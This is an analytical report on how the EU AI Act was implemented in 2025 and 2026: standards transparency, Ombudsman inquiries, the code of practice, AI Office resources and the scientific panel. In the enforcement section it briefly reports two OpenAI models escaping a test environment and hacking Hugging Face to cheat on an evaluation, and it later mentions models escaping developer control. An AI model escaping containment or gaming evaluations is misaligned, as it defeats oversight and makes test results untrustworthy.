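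Corporate Europe Observatory began asking about JTC 21 in December 2024. In the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), officials called transparency a key principle for standards organisations. They also said that participants shared the minutes among themselves and that data protection and copyright prevented wider publication. In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory formally requested the experts' affiliations and one working group's agendas and minutes. The Commission answered in late August that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the affiliations.

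The group had already complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July 2025 that CEN and CENELEC published neither the members' affiliations nor the minutes, and that large technology companies dominated the work. The group wanted the Commission to impose rules like those for its own expert groups. Consultants, for example, would have to disclose which clients they represented.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she put 13 questions to the Commission and asked to inspect internal documents, including a list of JTC 21's members. The Commission had said it was not responsible for what the standards organisations produced or how they produced it. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with two Court of Justice judgments. The court ruled in 2016 that the Commission must monitor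 such work in detail, and it ruled in 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest requires access to them.

In its reply of 12 February 2026, the European Commission accepted that it had a "central role" before, during and after the drafting of the standards. Seven of its officials followed JTC 21 as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit for regulation and compliance. In February 2025, about a dozen officials had reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with their scope and level of detail. The Commission would also assess each finished standard before citing it in the Official Journal, which gives the standard legal effect.

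The Commission conceded little on disclosure. It argued that the 2024 judgment applied only to standards already cited in the Official Journal, and that drafts, agendas and minutes were not part of EU law. It also argued that it would have to refuse access even if it held the documents, because releasing preparatory material would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which own the copyright and sell the finished standards. Five AI Office staff could log in to JTC 21's folders, but the files were stored on the standards organisations' platform, and the only affiliation they listed for each expert was the national body that had appointed them.

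The Commission answered the complaint about industry dominance by citing a survey by a JTC 21 task group. In the survey, civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. This total is hard to interpret without the membership list, because an independent consultant may work mainly for technology companies. The complainant wanted the experts to disclose ties of this kind.

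In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho noted that the court had never decided whether the public interest could also require access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting by mid-June to discuss whether the Commission had any legal means to demand more openness from the standards organisations.

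The first AI Act standard, which covers quality management systems, took legal effect while the inquiry was still open. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026) reports that the Official Journal cited the standard on 14 October 2026. On the Commission's reading of the 2024 judgment, the public can now demand access to the standard's text, but not to the minutes that would show how the experts arrived at it.

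The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 without a finding of maladministration. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), European Ombudsman Anjinho credited the Commission with taking concrete steps to keep the standards organisations accountable, meaningfully reviewing the finished standards and trying to involve civil society. But she encouraged it to press the organisations for more transparency and made a series of suggestions. The Commission is free to ignore them, and the decision does not require CEN and CENELEC to publish names or minutes.

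A change in the law could go further by requiring publication. The Parliament and the Council could add this requirement to the regulation on European standardisation that the Commission has proposed to replace the one from 2012 (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*).

### The arguments for and against publishing records

One argument for publication is that it helps outsiders detect capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises. Privacy International describes an example from another area of EU law. Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope proposed nearly identical wording to make the environmental data of individual data centres confidential, and the Commission adopted it almost word for word. The news organisation Investigate Europe could show this in April 2026 because it had the proposals to compare with the final text. In the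 dispute over the code of practice, researchers had no record of the workshops.

Publication also lets people who did not attend a meeting correct a mistake or answer an argument, if it comes early enough. CEN and CENELEC open draft standards to public comment. Napolitano reports that a draft on testing AI systems for bias reached this stage in October 2026. Outsiders can then object to the wording, but they still don't know which alternatives the experts rejected or who opposed them.

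The case for secrecy is strongest for technical detail. A record of how testers got past a model's safeguards could help an attacker repeat the method, and a description of a training technique could help a competitor. Neither concern justifies hiding that a meeting took place, which company attended or what the general subject was. The security concern also weakens over time, since the company may have fixed the weakness before the record is published.

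The effect of publication on candour is harder to judge. A company may be less willing to volunteer a problem if journalists and rivals will read about it two weeks later, and the AI Office relies on informal dialogue first. Some 1,500 Commission officials now publish minutes of their meetings with lobbyists, which suggests that publication does not make conversation impossible. But this is weak evidence about compliance meetings, because a company that admits a failed safety test risks a fine, whereas a lobbyist usually has little reason to hide the position they want the Commission to adopt. The AI Office can also compel a company to answer questions, so it does not depend entirely on candour, although it has to know what to ask.

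## August 2025 to July 2026: a year of duties without enforcement powers

Providers' duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's formal powers to enforce them began only a year later, so a company that admitted a failed safety test to the AI Office before August 2026 did not risk a fine.

Providers needed this time because the code of practice had appeared only 23 days before the duties began, and some of its measures, such as those on cybersecurity, take months to put in place. The AI Office also needed time to hire staff and prepare to use its powers.

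### Supervision by dialogue

The AI Office got its information from the providers. They had to notify it when they knew they were developing a model with systemic risk, and most of the relevant providers also took on the commitments in the code. The AI Office then held technical compliance dialogues with providers about how they could better assess and mitigate systemic risks. The European Commission wrote that these dialogues would continue after August 2026 and might intensify.

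During the first year, providers had a duty to cooperate, but the Commission could not penalize one that declined. After revelations about Anthropic's model Mythos, a Polish MEP asked whether the EU could enforce its rules. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen replied that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would "become mandatory" in August 2026, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, but no EU body could have compelled it to do so under the AI Act.

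The Commission's account does not include the number of meetings, the names of the companies or any change that a provider made as a result, so it is hard to tell how much the dialogues achieved. A company preparing for August 2026 had good reason to fix its weaknesses early, but it could also have used the talks to find out how little would satisfy the AI Office.

According to Stan, OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped a secure test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI already had a legal duty to report serious incidents, but until 2 August the Commission could not have fined it for refusing to answer questions.

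The Commission also promised leniency to companies that signed the code. In its answers on the code, it wrote that if a signatory did not carry out every commitment at once, the AI Office would treat it as acting in good faith and would not "reproach" it for violating the AI Act. The Commission was more cautious in its General FAQ, where it wrote that the AI Office would "not necessarily" consider that such a company had broken its commitments. A company could try to rely on the first wording, but the second leaves the AI Office free to decide case by case. The leniency was to last until 2 August 2026, after which the Commission would enforce full compliance.

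The promise cost the Commission little, since it could not fine anyone that year. It mainly gave companies another reason to sign.

### The adequacy assessment

Before companies could rely on the code, the AI Office and the AI Board had to assess whether it covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The Commission published a favourable opinion on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began (CADE, *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*). The Board also found the code adequate in a separate assessment. The two bodies had three weeks to examine the code, which contains 40 measures according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025).

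The code arrived late, which made rejecting it unattractive because companies would have started the year without a recognised way to show compliance. The Act allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if the code was late or inadequate, but drafting them would have taken months and reopened the disputes of the previous winter.

The assessment is not final. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, notes that the code remains subject to monitoring and possible adaptation. The AI Office has said it will review the code at least every two years. If it changes the code, existing signatories must decide whether to sign the new version.

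### Who signed and who refused

The code's signatories include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral, Microsoft, Amazon and the German companies Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. Some signed with reservations. Google said in July 2025 that it would sign, but warned that the Act and the code could slow the development of AI in Europe and that some requirements might expose trade secrets.

Meta refused to sign the code, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that month that it created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the scope of the AI Act. The Commission maintains that the code adds no duties to those in the Act. If a measure in the code did go further than the Act, Meta could skip it and still comply with the law, but would have to explain how it complied.

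Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the code harmful to innovation and the copyright chapter an overreach. Apple was invited to the provider workshops but is not on the list of signatories. Chinese developers were also missing from the list in February 2026, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026).

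The newsletter counted 29 signatories at that time, including xAI, and an earlier version of the Commission's list has the same total. The later list has 22. It adds AI Studio Delta and drops eight names, including Lawise, Cyber Institute and Humane Technology, but no large developer. The Commission's page does not explain the change. Signatories can withdraw at any time, and the Commission lets potential future providers sign, so some of the eight may have withdrawn or may never have had a model the code applied to. The total matters less for supervision than whether the companies with the most capable models are on the list, and of those in the United States, only Meta is wholly absent.

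### What a signature changes

A company has the same duties under the Act whether or not it signs. Signing affects how the company shows that it meets those duties and what the AI Office examines.

| | Signatory of the full code | Company that has not signed |
|---|---|---|
| Duties in the AI Act | Apply in full | Apply in full |
| Way to show compliance | Following the code | Other adequate means, for instance a gap analysis that compares the company's measures with the code |
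| Focus of supervision | Whether the company keeps its commitments | Whether the company's own measures satisfy the Act |
| Requests for information and model access | No increase announced | Possibly more, throughout the model's life |
| Incomplete measures before August 2026 | Treated as good faith | No such promise |

A company that signs only part of the code, as xAI did, has these benefits only for the matters in that part.

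The prospect of more information requests put little pressure on companies in the first year, when answering was voluntary. From August 2026 the requests could become burdensome, because a company that hasn't signed the code may have to explain each significant change to its models in detail. Christoph argues that visibly treating signatories and non-signatories differently would give companies such as Meta a concrete reason to sign. But the difference has to reflect a real need for information. If the AI Office sent requests mainly to put pressure on companies that refused to sign, the voluntary code would become compulsory in practice, and a company could challenge the requests as disproportionate.

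### The Signatory Taskforce

In early 2026, the AI Office set up a Signatory Taskforce to help companies apply the code consistently. The AI Office chairs it, and any signatory can join. Most have joined, according to *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026).

Taskforce members discuss how to carry out the commitments and how new research or technology affects those commitments. They may comment on the AI Office's draft guidance, and the AI Office can use the meetings to tell them what it expects. The Taskforce cannot adopt guidance itself, and its comments do not replace public consultations. But companies that comment early can influence which questions a draft covers before the public sees it in consultation.

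The rules require the Taskforce to meet once a year, and by 17 July 2026 it had met four times. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes the latest meeting, where the AI Office explained how providers can study the use of a model after its release to find risks that earlier tests missed. The Office also went through the measure that requires signatories to tell rightsholders which web crawlers they use to collect training data and whether these follow robots.txt, the file that sets out what crawlers may copy from a website.

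The most delicate subject was "marginal-risk" clauses. Many developers have a safety framework, which sets out the precautions they will take as their models become more capable. A marginal-risk clause in such a framework applies when a competitor releases a potentially unsafe model and the developer considers releasing its own in response. The usual argument is that one more such model adds little danger. This argument is weak because every developer can point to another. The AI Office told the members to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

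The AI Office gave this important interpretation of the safety chapter in a meeting of the companies that the chapter is meant to restrain. CADE's account does not record what counts as exceptional or what any company argued.

The AI Office has published the Taskforce's rules of procedure and list of members in a document called the Vademecum. It has also promised to register the meetings and publish high-level summaries, subject to commercial confidentiality. This is more than it promised for the provider workshops of 2024 and 2025, whose minutes were meant only for participants in the drafting. But outsiders will rarely be able to connect a change in guidance to a particular company from a high-level summary.

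Werner compares the Taskforce to the one for the EU's code on disinformation. Fact-checkers and civil society groups can sign the disinformation code and sit on its taskforce alongside the platforms. Only current or future model providers can sign the code for general-purpose models. The AI Office can gather the views of others for the Taskforce, but rightsholders, researchers and downstream providers have no seats of their own.

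### The dispute over energy data

The Act requires providers, except those covered by the open-source exception, to record their models' energy consumption in the technical documentation. If the consumption is unknown, the provider can base the figure on the computing resources used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The code contains an exemption for missing energy data. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green MEP, called this a loophole and asked the Commission to fix it during the adequacy assessment, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*. Three days later, the Commission declared the code adequate.

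The public would not see the figure in either case, because providers do not have to publish their technical documentation.

Lagodinsky had a strong argument, because the Act already provides for missing data. A company that rents computing power may not know how much electricity the data centre used, but it should know roughly how much computation the training took, since its duties depend on this number. Suppose training took 10^25 operations on chips that each performed 4 × 10^14 operations a second and drew one kilowatt, including cooling. The chips would have run for about 7 million hours in total and used about 7 gigawatt-hours. This figure could be far off if the assumptions about the chips were wrong, but the Act allows estimates.

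The best defence of the exemption is that rough estimates from different companies would be hard to compare, but that is a reason to label an estimate as uncertain rather than leave it out. The Commission has begun to work on making estimates comparable. Digital Watch's *Consultation opens on measuring AI energy consumption and emissions in the EU* describes a study meant to produce a common way of measuring.

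The Commission instead told Lagodinsky that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate, not amend individual parts. In October 2025 he complained to the European Ombudsman that the exemption violated the Act and made the duty unenforceable, as Bertuzzi reported. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*). She asked the Commission to address the energy rules and to explain why it thought it could not assess single elements of the code (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*).

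The Commission's position was weaker than it sounded because, even if it could not rewrite the experts' text, it could have stated in its opinion that the code did not fully cover the energy duty. The AI Office can also start a formal update of the code without waiting for the two-year review.

Lagodinsky had also suggested that the Commission approve the code through an implementing act. Anjinho asked how the Commission would decide whether to do so, but the July 2026 amendment removed this power before she closed the case.

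On 8 October 2026 Anjinho announced that she had closed the inquiry and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy consumption data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). Her advice does not bind the Commission.

The experts could not legally narrow the duty, because the Act ranks above the code and still binds a signatory that leaves out its energy data. But in practice the exemption may work much as Lagodinsky feared. The AI Office focuses on whether signatories follow the code, so it has little reason to look for a figure that the code lets them omit. If the Commission tried to fine a signatory for the omission, it would have to prove intent or negligence, and the company could reply that it had followed a code the Commission itself had declared adequate.

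### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, and the Council gave its final approval in late June 2026, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. The law gave the AI Office more products to supervise.

| What needs supervision | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | The AI Office, as before |
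| AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model | The AI Office |
| AI systems integrated into very large online platforms or search engines | The AI Office |
| AI systems used by EU institutions | The European Data Protection Supervisor |
| Other AI systems | National authorities |

The original Act already let the AI Office supervise systems that a company builds on its own model. The amendment made this authority exclusive and extended it to the platforms. The AI Office would supervise a CV-sorting tool that Mistral builds on its own model, for example, while a national authority would supervise one that another software firm builds on the same model. The change spares companies such as OpenAI and Google from answering to one supervisor for a model and to 27 others for the chatbot that runs on it.

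The AI Office also gained new rules to enforce. From 2 December 2026 the Act bans AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material. Providers must take reasonable safety measures to prevent such misuse where it is reasonably foreseeable, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). The AI Office has authority over xAI's chatbot Grok on two grounds, because xAI developed the underlying model and because Grok is part of the platform X.

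The amendment did not change providers' duties or the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a post on the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor, confirms that the powers still began on 2 August. Some companies had hoped for a second year without enforcement.

### Staff and budget

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, by Virkkunen's count, up from about 125 listed on an older Commission page. Many do not supervise companies, because the AI Office also promotes AI research and investment. Two units do most of the enforcement. One handles regulation and compliance, and the other examines how risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control are managed in the most advanced models. Together they had 71 staff when enforcement began, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

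Stan put the second unit's staff at 36 in late July 2026, while Virkkunen had told the Parliament that it had more than 40, most with technical backgrounds. Vacancies or different ways of counting temporary staff could explain the difference. Either way, the unit is small for its task. A serious evaluation of a single model can occupy a whole team, but if 30 models passed the 10^25 threshold, the unit would have little more than one person for each.

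The AI Office's budget is also limited. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written soon after the duties took effect in August 2025, puts it at €46.5 million, citing the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The British AI Security Institute, which tests models but does not enforce a law like the AI Act, started with £100 million, though the two sums may not cover the same period. At least two people had left the AI Office for the institute in 2025. The AI Office is competing for scarce specialists with a richer public body as well as with the companies it supervises.

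The think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. According to Christoph's summary of its report, the planned staff and budget looked inadequate for the enforcement work ahead. Christoph adds that the Digital Omnibus worsens the shortage, because the same office must now also supervise chatbots and platform features.

The Commission expects about 40 more posts in the two units during 2027. If it fills them all and nobody leaves, the units will have about 111 people. That is still 49 short of Pour Demain's figure, and the real gap is larger because some of the 111 will work on AI systems rather than models.

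## June 2025 to October 2026: appointing the scientific panel and other advisers

The AI Office's two main enforcement units are too small to have a specialist for every question about an advanced model, and the AI Act gives them a scientific panel of outside experts. In 2024, the AI Office wrote its own criteria for choosing the chairs of the code of practice. For the panel, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) set rules in advance that bind the Commission. They cover who can be a member, how members vote and what the Commission must publish.

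### The call for applications

The Commission accepted applications from 16 June to 14 September 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Candidates had 90 days, compared with 26 for the code chairs. Under the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025), they had to prove expertise in at least one of eight areas:

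- testing what models can do, how they tend to behave and what effects they have;
- methods of risk assessment;
- technical safeguards, such as filters and watermarks, and risk management inside companies;
- risks from misuse and deployment, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, manipulation, discrimination and harm to fundamental rights;
- the use of models for cyberattacks;
- providers' own security, for example against theft of a model's parameters;
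- emergent risks, such as deceptive behaviour or models that copy themselves;
- measurement of the computation used in training.

These areas match the extra duties for models with systemic risk much better than the four duties that apply to every provider. Copyright is not among them, and fundamental rights are grouped in the same area as nuclear weapons. A candidate who knew only copyright law would have struggled to qualify, although the panel does include Céline Castets-Renard, one of the two law professors who led the work on the code's copyright chapter.

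Applicants also needed a PhD in a relevant field or equivalent experience, and "proven scientific impact" on research into AI or its effects. They could add a statement from a public authority in their country vouching for their expertise, which gave governments an informal way to back a candidate. The Commission made the selection and had to consult the AI Board only on the number of seats.

Under the gender rule, if two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission must prefer the one from the underrepresented gender. The rule has less effect if the Commission grades candidates on a detailed scale, because two specialists in different fields will rarely get equal scores. The Commission says it followed the rule, but its description of the selection contains no scores.

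Qualified candidates who did not get a seat go on a reserve list, which lasts as long as the panel's two-year term. If the Commission dismisses a member, for example for taking a job at an AI company, it normally picks the replacement from this list and must try to preserve the panel's mix of expertise, nationality and gender. The regulation requires the Commission to publish the names of the members but not those on the reserve list.

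### The nationality arithmetic

The regulation groups the 27 member states with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to the European Economic Area (EEA). Each of these 30 countries should have at least one national on the panel, and none may have more than three. Together, their nationals must fill at least four-fifths of the seats.

At least four-fifths of the panel's 60 seats, or 48, must go to nationals of the 30 countries, which leaves at most 12 for the rest of the world. Each country gets one seat, and at least 18 more go to second and third nationals of the same countries. No country can have more than three seats, or 5% of the panel. This maximum does not limit the group's combined share, since 30 countries could fill 90 seats under it. The Commission can leave a country out if it has no qualified applicant, or if filling its seat would leave a gap in the panel's expertise.

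The European Commission has published the names and nationalities of all 60 members, and the list meets the rules.

| | Rule for 60 seats | Published list |
|---|---|---|
| EU and EEA nationals | At least 48 | 49 |
| Nationals of other countries | At most 12 | 11 |
| EU and EEA countries with a member | 30, if each has a suitable applicant | 29; nobody from Liechtenstein |
| Most members from one EU or EEA country | 3 | 3, from each of seven countries |

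The seven countries with the maximum number of members are Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden. Another 16 countries have one member each. Of the 11 other members, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States have two each, and Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine have one each.

The Commission used all but one of the places open to other nationals. Zenner and Kutterer had warned in 2024 that merit and national balance would conflict. A fourth German could not get a seat, even if outstanding and competing against weak candidates from elsewhere. But the rule is based on nationality rather than workplace, so Europeans at foreign universities can help fill the quota. Castets-Renard, for instance, counts as French, although she was teaching in Ottawa when the AI Office made her a vice-chair.

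### The wait for the appointments

The European Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, 260 days after applications closed. Its announcement, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), gave no reason for the wait. The selection was complicated because replacing one candidate with another from a different country could leave the panel short of experts on a subject such as cyberattacks. AI Office staff also had to check applicants' declarations against public information. However, the same office had picked the 13 code chairs in five weeks.

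By June 2026, providers' duties had applied for ten months, during which nobody could have issued a qualified alert. This made little practical difference, because the Commission could not yet compel a provider to answer questions. More seriously, the delay left the panel only two months to organise itself before enforcement began.

The members choose a chair and vice-chair by simple majority, and the Commission then appoints them. The panel nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium as vice-chair. Like the other members, they serve renewable two-year terms.

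### Who counts as independent

Members may not work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one, at any time during their term. The regulation limits this ban to relationships "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity", but the call omits these words. Taken literally, the call would exclude anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription, and it could exclude a professor whose university runs its own AI system. The Commission can hardly have meant that, because most of the members work in academia. The rest, it says, work in organisations linked to the public sector, in independent research or in civil society.

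Every applicant had to disclose most other ties in a declaration of interests. It covers the previous five years of employment, consulting and unpaid posts, as well as seats on boards, research funding and expert opinions given to regulators or courts. Applicants also had to list current investments of more than €10,000 in a single company with an interest in the panel's work, and any relevant interests of their partner, children or parents.

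A declared interest does not automatically disqualify an applicant. If Commission staff find a conflict, they can reject the applicant or appoint them with restrictions, such as exclusion from certain meetings, drafts or votes.

| Situation | Does the rule exclude the expert? | Does the form cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Works for a model provider | Yes | Yes |
| Has a personal consulting contract with a provider | Yes, at least if it could affect independence | Yes |
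| Left a provider last year | No | Yes |
| Owns €50,000 of a provider's shares | Not automatically | Yes |
| Works for an institute that gets a provider's research grant | Not automatically | Yes |
| Works for an evaluator that a provider pays to test its models | Not automatically | The job, yes; the evaluator's clients, less clearly |

Evaluators are organisations that test models for dangerous abilities, often before release and with the developer's cooperation. Suppose a provider hires an evaluator to test its next model, and one of the evaluator's researchers sits on the panel. The provider's contract is with the evaluator, so the researcher has neither a job nor a contract with the provider and passes the independence test. The form asks about "support" for the expert's research organisation, including non-monetary support, which would cover free access to a model. A testing fee is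 payment for a service, so an applicant could argue that it is not support. A careful applicant would mention it anyway, because the last question on the form asks about anything else that might seem to undermine independence.

Several members have a background of this kind. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024. Hjalmar Wijk has worked at METR, an American nonprofit that has tested models for several developers. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI until 2024. The rule allows this because it sets no waiting period for former employees.

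Few people have tested the most advanced models before release, and most of them could do so only because a developer gave them access. Without these evaluators, the panel would have known the testing methods mainly from publications. But their dependence on access is a weakness even when developers don't pay them, because an evaluator that offends a developer may not get to test that developer's next model.

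An alert needs the support of more than half the panel, which limits the harm that one biased member can do. A biased rapporteur, the member who leads the work on a task, would be a bigger problem. The regulation requires the Commission to consider conflicts of interest when it assigns tasks, so the Commission can keep an evaluator's staff away from work on that evaluator's clients. The public can read the members' declarations, but the Commission does not have to publish the restrictions it imposes or the names of members who step aside from a task.

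The declarations are a clear improvement on 2024, when the AI Office announced the 13 code chairs without their declarations. The Commission publishes the biographies and declarations of all 60 members in one document. It keeps each declaration online only while the person is a member, and it promised in the call to use technical measures to keep the forms out of search results. A journalist checking a former member's ties will therefore need a copy saved while the declaration was online.

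### The authors of the code as advisers on its enforcement

Four of the 13 people who led the drafting of the code are on the panel. Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald chaired working groups, and Markus Anderljung and Castets-Renard were vice-chairs. They know why each measure is in the code and which alternatives the drafters rejected, which will help the AI Office when a company claims to have followed a vague commitment.

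The four would be assessing their own work if the panel had to judge the code itself, for instance in one of the AI Office's regular reviews or when a company that did not sign the code argues that its own methods are better. The independence rule does not cover this, because it concerns only ties to companies. The Commission could give such tasks to some of the other 56 members.

### Alerts, data requests and pay

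The panel's strongest instrument is the qualified alert, which needs the support of a simple majority of all members, at least 31 of the 60. The regulation also lets the panel provide for votes by "silence procedure", in which members who do not object before a deadline count as agreeing. The regulation does not exclude alerts from this procedure, so one might pass without 31 members actively voting for it.

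Within two weeks of receiving a complete alert, the AI Office must either use one of its formal powers, such as a request for information, or close the alert. If it first asks for more information, the two weeks start when it receives the answer. If it acts, the secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two other members to advise on the measures. If it closes the alert, the regulation does not require it to give the panel reasons.

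The panel cannot demand documents from a company. It can ask the AI Office to have the Commission do so, in four steps:

1. A rapporteur whom the secretariat has appointed drafts the request. It must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the panel is asking for no more than it needs.
2. At least a third of the members, which is 20 people, authorise it.
3. The AI Office decides within two weeks whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it refuses, it must give reasons.
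4. If the Commission sends the request and the provider answers, the AI Office gives the rapporteur and up to two contributors access for a limited time. It can still withhold the material if it foresees a risk to security or confidentiality.

This procedure is poorly suited to alerts. If the rapporteur finds something alarming in the provider's files, at most three people will have seen the evidence. An alert then needs votes from at least 28 others, who have only a description to go on. Access is restricted because a document that 60 people in dozens of institutions can open is hard to keep secret. But the most serious warning will probably rest on the most confidential material, and members who cannot read it may hesitate to vote for the alert.

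Panel members can start work on an alert on their own initiative, but they depend on the AI Office for provider data, because only a rapporteur appointed by the panel's secretariat can ask for it. The AI Office runs the secretariat together with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The secretariat also proposes the panel's rules of procedure and must agree to them. These arrangements protect members well from the companies' influence but less well from the Commission's, although the AI Act forbids members to take instructions from anyone.

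Panel members receive no salary, but the Commission reimburses their travel and pays rapporteurs and contributors for tasks that the AI Office has requested. Members are not paid for work on unrequested alerts, even if it takes weeks. This makes the panel cheap and means that few members will rely on the Commission for income. It also gives members more reason to answer the AI Office's questions than to look for problems the office has missed, although alerts are meant to report such problems.

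National authorities can also ask for the panel's help, for instance with investigating a product built on a general-purpose model. The AI Office decides on these requests within two weeks, considering the panel's capacity and whether all member states have fair access to it. With 60 part-time experts for 27 countries, the office may have to refuse some requests.

### What the Commission must publish about the panel

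Article 12 of the regulation requires the secretariat to publish the following without undue delay:

- the members' names;
- their CVs and their declarations of interests, confidentiality and commitment;
- the rules of procedure;
- opinions and recommendations, unless they would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests;
- who took part in the panel's hearings with outsiders, and the conclusions.

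The list does not include the panel's minutes, agendas, voting results or the names of the rapporteurs, although the AI Board's agendas and minutes are supposed to be public. A citizen could still request the panel's minutes under the law on access to documents, if the secretariat keeps any.

It is unclear whether the Commission must publish a qualified alert. Alerting the AI Office is one of the panel's tasks under the Act, so an alert could count as an opinion given in the course of those tasks. The Commission could also treat it as a separate kind of document. Security and the potential damage to a wrongly suspected company are good reasons to delay publication. These reasons do not apply once the AI Office has closed an alert, and publishing it then would let outsiders judge whether the office was right to take no action.

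The panel publishes no minutes, but the AI Office must report regularly to the AI Board on the panel's requests for provider data and on how the Office decided them. If the Board's minutes record these reports, the public could learn that the AI Office had refused a request.

### The special meeting of 9 October 2026

On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting with Commissioner Henna Virkkunen after several incidents in which models had escaped their developers' control. Members also discussed monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing and why, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems.

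The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that after the meeting, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission calls these the AI Office's requests, so the panel apparently did not have to use its own procedure, which requires 20 supporters. This was faster, and the companies must answer the questions regardless of who proposed them. But the Commission has not said which questions came from the panel or whether the AI Office rejected any.

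The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November, nearly six months after the appointments. AI Office staff presented their enforcement work and the subjects on which they wanted scientific advice, and members could propose others. In the afternoon, the panel discussed what its initial work should cover on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and social risks, weapons, and loss of control.

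The Commission's reports on the two meetings mention no qualified alert and no formal opinion. An alert would have added little in October, since its main effect is to prompt the AI Office to act, which it was already doing. Alerts matter more when the AI Office has not noticed a danger or would prefer not to act on it, and no publicly known case of this kind has yet come before the panel.

### Other ways to become an adviser

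The Commission also takes advice on AI from people whom it chose under quite different rules.

| | Role | How they got the position | Rule on ties to companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Advises on general-purpose models and can issue alerts | Open call; the Commission appoints | No job or contract with a provider; public declarations |
| Advisory Forum | Gives the views of industry, civil society and academia | The Commission appoints; some EU agencies and standards bodies have permanent seats | Company employees can be members |
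| Lead scientific adviser | Advises the AI Office from within | Staff recruitment | Rules for EU staff |
| Envoy for industrial AI | Advises the Commission's president and Virkkunen | The Commission appointed him as a special adviser | No conflict between the advisory duties and outside activities |

The Commission appointed the Advisory Forum on the same day as the panel. The forum has 174 members, according to *News, Publications and Consultations from the Past Week*, a bulletin from eco, the German internet industry association. The EU's fundamental rights and cybersecurity agencies have permanent seats, as do the standards bodies.

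The panel relies on its members' independence, but Forum members can openly speak for an interest, so the Forum relies on a balance between them. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that on 16 November 2026 the Forum elected one co-chair for its non-commercial members and one for its commercial members. The first is Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, and the second is Catarina Nunes Santos, an executive at the Portuguese AI company Starkdata. The AI Office has suggested AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for advice. The Forum cannot issue a qualified alert or ask for a provider's documents, so a member with a commercial interest can do no more harm than give bad advice, which other members can contradict.

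The lead scientific adviser is part of the AI Office. The Commission announced the post in 2024, when it set up the office, to ensure the scientific quality of its model evaluations. A staff member can see confidential files every day and, unlike a panel member, does not need 20 colleagues' permission to request one. The Commission checks a recruit's interests under the EU's staff rules before hiring, but the public learns less about them because Article 12, which makes the panel's declarations public, does not cover staff.

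### The dispute over the AI envoy

Two days after it appointed the panel, the Commission named the Danish businessman Jim Hagemann Snabe as its special envoy for industrial AI. According to the European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*, he advises President Ursula von der Leyen and Virkkunen and will write a report on industrial AI. His remit has "a particular focus on AI infrastructure, including data centres". He advises the commissioner responsible for the rules on general-purpose models but has no role in enforcing those rules.

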